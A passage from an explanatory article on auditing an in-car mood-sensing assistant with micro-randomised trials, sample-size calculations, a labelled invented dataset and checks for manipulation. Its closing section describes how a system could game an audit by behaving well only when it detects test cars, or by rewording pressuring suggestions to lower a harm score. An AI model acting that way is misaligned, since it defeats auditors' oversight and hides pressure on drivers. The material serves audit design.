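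The researchers suggest that answering a daily question about mood may itself help people. They can't separate this effect from ordinary recovery, because every group got the question. In the car audit, too, everyone answers the same questions, so any benefit from answering should be about the same whatever the car does.

### Randomising at the moment of action

After the silent weeks, the auditor runs a micro-randomised trial. Instead of assigning each person to one treatment at the start, as an ordinary trial does, it randomly assigns a treatment at every "decision point", possibly hundreds of times per person. Qian, Walton and colleagues explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that this balances unmeasured differences between moments, as ordinary randomisation balances differences between people.

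In the car, a decision point is an alert. The software records which action it would choose from its menu of dimmed lights, a slow playlist, cooler air and a sponsored coffee suggestion. With equal probability, it then takes that action, takes one drawn at random from the same menu, or does nothing. Comparing the chosen action with nothing shows whether the system helps, and comparing it with a random action shows whether the software chooses better than chance. To learn whether the timing of the alerts matters, the auditor would also have to randomise at some moments without an alert.

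The quantity to estimate is called the causal excursion effect:

effect = average of (outcome if the car acts now − outcome if it does nothing now)

The average covers every moment at which acting would be appropriate. The auditor can't see what would happen both with and without the action at the same moment, so the auditor compares the average outcomes of moments when the car was randomly assigned to act and moments when it was randomly assigned not to. "Excursion" means that the car departs briefly from its usual schedule, with its earlier actions unchanged. The effect of tonight's playlist therefore includes any boredom from the past month's playlists.

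That matters because effects can fade. HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of an exercise app, randomly assigned people five times a day to get a walking suggestion, a stretching suggestion or nothing. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments* (Lin and Qian, 2025) analyses the trial's data and reports that walking suggestions raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 107% at the start of the trial, but by 21% on average over the whole trial. Stretching suggestions had no detectable effect.

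HeartSteps sent nothing to people who seemed to be driving. A car can't follow that rule, so the auditor needs a narrower one. The car should randomise only on a steady stretch of road, never while the driver is merging or turning, and at most once per trip so that one action doesn't affect the result of the next. The auditor should stop the trial if lane-keeping gets worse.

A trial of this kind has already used mood as its outcome. Figueroa, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing digital mental health*, analysed the 373 StayWell participants who got random tips. Each day the software picked one of six types of tip or none, and three hours later people rated their mood from 1 to 9. No type improved the average rating by more than 0.06 points, and the upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were only about 0.16 points, or 0.08 standard deviations. Average mood rose during the first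 two weeks whichever tips people got, so a before-and-after comparison would again have made the tips look effective.

### How many observations the audit needs

For two equal groups of independent observations, the number needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If *d* is 0.2, *n* is about 392, so the three arms together need about 1,176 observations. Halving *d* to 0.1 raises *n* to about 1,570.

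Ratings from the same driver are not independent, because some people are nearly always cheerful. Suppose such lasting differences between drivers account for 30% of the variation in ratings (ρ = 0.3). If each driver stays in one arm and gives *m* ratings, the auditor must multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 ratings per driver, this factor is 6.7, so each arm needs about 2,630 ratings from 132 drivers.

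If every driver gets every treatment, the lasting differences cancel out, and *n* shrinks to 392 × 0.7, or about 275 ratings per arm. But people may also respond differently to the same playlist. If the effect varies between drivers with a standard deviation of τ, and each driver gives *m* ratings per arm, the number of drivers needed is

*N* = 7.85 × [τ² + 2(1 − ρ) ÷ *m*] ÷ *d*²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. The table applies these formulas to a comparison of two arms, with *d* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3.

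| Design | Ratings per driver | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver in one arm | 1 | 784 |
| Each driver in one arm | 20 | 264 |
| Every driver in both arms, same effect on everyone | 20 in each | 14 |
| Every driver in both arms, τ = 0.2 | 20 in each | 22 |
| Every driver in both arms, τ = 0.2 | 100 in each | 11 |

In the last two rows, collecting five times as many ratings per driver only halves the number of drivers needed, because more data on the same people can't show how others would respond. Trials this small also need a few more drivers than the formula gives, because it is an approximation that works best with large numbers.

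Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021), in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, give a more general version that allows ratings close together in time to resemble each other. It assumes no underlying trend and no carryover from one treatment to the next. The medical study described in *combined N-of-1 trials to assess open-label placebo treatment for antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* used this method to plan its size. With 112 daily ratings from each of 18 patients, it would have a 93% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points on an 11-point scale.

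Lin and Qian provide a sample-size formula for micro-randomised trials with several options. In their example, 93 people with 210 decision points each are enough to detect a difference of only 0.053 standard deviations between two kinds of message. Each kind is used 30% of the time, giving 5,859 observations per kind, close to the 5,590 from the simple formula. In their simulations, the chance of detecting an effect fell when they overestimated how often people would be available, but not when a person's successive outcomes were correlated. An auditor should therefore use a low estimate of availability.

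### An invented set of results

The following data are invented. Each of the 120 drivers has 30 usable alerts over about eight weeks, or 3,600 in total. Drivers rate their mood from 0 to 100 when they park, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20.

| What the car did | Alerts | Average mood on arrival | Trips with a sponsored purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 1,200 | 56.0 | 96 (8%) |
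| Random action | 1,200 | 55.5 | 36 (3%) |
| Nothing | 1,200 | 54.0 | 24 (2%) |

The chosen action improved mood by 2 points (0.1 standard deviations) compared with no action, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the carmaker could truthfully advertise that its system makes drivers feel better. But random actions achieved three quarters of that gain. The chosen action beat them by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.1 to 2.1), so there is no good evidence that the software's choices improve mood more than random ones.

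They clearly help sales. Purchases were four times as common with the chosen action as with nothing, a difference of 6 percentage points with an interval from 4.3 to 7.7. (These intervals treat every alert as independent. A real analysis would allow for each driver's repeated ratings and purchases, and *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) gives methods for yes-or-no outcomes.)

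The auditor can use the logs to find where the extra sales came from. Suppose the software chose the coffee suggestion in 720 of its 1,200 alerts, and 86 of those (12%) led to a purchase. The random arm made the same suggestion 300 times, and 18 (6%) led to a purchase. If the wording was identical, the software doubled the success rate by choosing when to make the suggestion and to whom. That alone doesn't prove manipulation, because the software may have found the drivers who wanted coffee. But it gives the auditor reason to check what those moments have in common.

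### Tests aimed at manipulation

Telling drivers what the system does, as suggested earlier, works best as an experiment. A random half of the drivers read a plain explanation of what triggers the coffee suggestion and who pays for it, while the others see the carmaker's usual notice. If many more of the informed drivers switch the feature off over the next month, that is evidence against the system. With 60 drivers in each group, the test could reliably detect a rise in switch-offs from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 drivers in each group.

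A low switch-off rate wouldn't show that people approve, because they may not have read the explanation or may never change settings. The auditor should also confirm that the switch works. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reviewed official audits of online platforms in the EU and found that auditors applied different standards to the same rule. YouTube's auditors reported comparing recommendations before and after changing the settings. Facebook and Instagram's auditors described checking that the option was available and easy to reach.

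To test whether money influences the software's choices, the carmaker retrains it with the commercial part of its reward set to zero, and the auditor compares the original and retrained versions on randomly assigned trips. Retraining is necessary because software that has stopped learning will keep suggesting coffee even if the payments stop. If coffee suggestions fall from 60% of chosen actions to 15% and drivers' mood stays the same or improves, the payments were influencing the car's choices.

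If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The new version may not have trained for long enough, or another part of the reward, such as time spent talking to the assistant, may favour the same behaviour. The carmaker may also restore the incentive by keeping whichever version earns most. To check for this, auditors need access to the reward formula, the code and the release decisions. Researchers have started to examine recommenders this way, for example in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026).

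The auditor should also compare tired, lonely and young users with everyone else, since averages can hide harm to a susceptible few. Drivers can report their sleep and loneliness in a questionnaire that the carmaker never sees. Using the car's own "tired" label instead would be circular. If purchases rose much more among tired drivers than among others, but their mood improved no more, that would count against the system. The test couldn't show why their purchases rose more, since tired people may just want coffee more, but asking them the next day whether they were glad they stopped would help.

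Subgroup tests need far more data. If tired drivers account for half of the alerts, an auditor needs about 1,570 observations per arm to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effect on them and the effect on other drivers. If they account for a tenth, the auditor needs about 4,360. The auditor must also name the groups in advance. In the StayWell trial, people with mild depression improved more with the learning software than with random tips. But the researchers tested several subgroups and looked for this difference only after the main comparison had failed, so it should be tested in another trial before anyone advertises it.

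An auditor can test how a system treats children without experimenting on real users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes how auditors write scripts that imitate particular users and then examine what the platform shows them. A car's auditor could replay the same journey to the software with the profile of a 17-year-old and then that of a 40-year-old. Different offers would be evidence that the software treats young people differently, but they wouldn't show how a real teenager would react.

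Finally, the auditor can look for dependence. After three months of use, the auditor turns off the mood features for a random half of the drivers for two weeks. It would be worrying if these drivers felt worse than owners who never had the features on, so the auditor needs a group of those owners from the start. Feeling worse than drivers who keep the features could mean only that they miss something pleasant. Suppose the usual rating is 54 without the features and 56 with them. If drivers drop to 50 when the features stop, they may have become less able to calm themselves.

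Averaging ten ratings per driver would reduce the number of drivers needed per group from 392 to about 145 to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is still more than this audit has. Two weeks may also be too short to tell a passing annoyance from a lasting change, and three months of use can't show the effects of ten years.

### Records an outside auditor needs

Most of these tests fail without good logs. *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety* describes an earlier StayWell study in which a coding error sent random messages to everyone, including people whose messages the learning software should have chosen. The researchers had to use a before-and-after comparison instead. In the later trial, another error forced them to remove 97 people. A log of what the software was supposed to do would have missed both errors, so the car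 must also record what it delivered.

| Record | What it lets the auditor check |
|---|---|
| Each estimate, with its probability and software version | Whether the labels match self-reports, and whether an update changed them |
| Every decision point, including those the car skipped | Whether the company left out inconvenient moments |
| The options available and the probability of each | Whether the randomisation was fair |
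| The action the car delivered, and who paid for it | Whether the drivers got what the trial assigned |
| Self-reports, including unanswered requests | Whether missing answers distort the result |
| Purchases, lane-keeping and hard braking | Whether a better mood came at a cost |
| The reward formula, its weights and past versions | What the company trained and selected the software to do |
| Every time someone switched the system off | Whether informed people keep it, and whether "off" lasts |

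The probabilities matter because they may differ from one moment to the next. If the car plays music in 80% of very stressful moments and 20% of mild ones, the people who got music were more stressed on average to begin with, so a simple comparison of averages is misleading. The standard analysis corrects for this by giving more weight to the less likely assignments, which is impossible if nobody recorded the probabilities.

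This is far more data than an ordinary driver's car should keep. The volunteers should consent to it separately, and the auditor should store it under codes instead of names and delete it on a fixed date. Public records can supplement this data. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents, including the study of basketball players' photographs described earlier, with what companies disclosed.

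### How a company could game the audit

The simplest way to cheat an audit is to behave well only during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, until regulators exposed this in 2015. Similarly, software that can identify the volunteers' cars could stop suggesting coffee in those cars. The auditor should therefore compare the volunteers' logs with anonymous totals from the rest of the fleet, and repeat the main checks after each major update.

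A company can also benefit from missing answers. In the StayWell trial, people who got only the mood question answered 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those whose tips came from the learning software. Suppose the car's actions have no effect on mood and the true average is 54 in every arm, but the chosen actions annoy some drivers into not answering. If the unhappiest 10%, who average 30, don't answer, the rest average (54 − 3) ÷ 0.9, or 56.7. The car then appears to have improved mood by 2.7 points, more than in the invented trial, even though mood didn't change. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problem in detail. At the least, the auditor should report the response rate for each arm and recalculate the result with pessimistic guesses for the missing ratings.

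A company can also lower a published score without reducing the harm it is meant to measure. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a platform that has to keep its score for harmful content below a limit. The platform can replace a harmful post with a version that means the same but scores lower. Suppose 40% of a car's suggestions press tired drivers to buy something, and an automatic checker rates one wording 0.9 for pressure and an equivalent wording 0.1. If the other suggestions score 0, switching from the first wording to the second cuts the car's average score from 0.36 to 0.04, although the drivers are under the same pressure.

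Burnat and Davidson solve this by grouping equivalent wordings and giving each the highest score in its group. Both wordings then count as 0.9, and the car scores 0.36 whichever it uses. If every harmful group has a top score of at least 0.9, the auditor can also conclude that no more than 0.36 ÷ 0.9, or 40%, of the car's suggestions are actually harmful. Burnat and Davidson proved this for a fixed, published list of correctly grouped wordings and tested it on synthetic data. An assistant built on a language model can produce a new wording on every trip, so no list will cover them all. For such a car, the auditor should rely more on what drivers bought and how they felt afterwards than on a score for what the assistant said.
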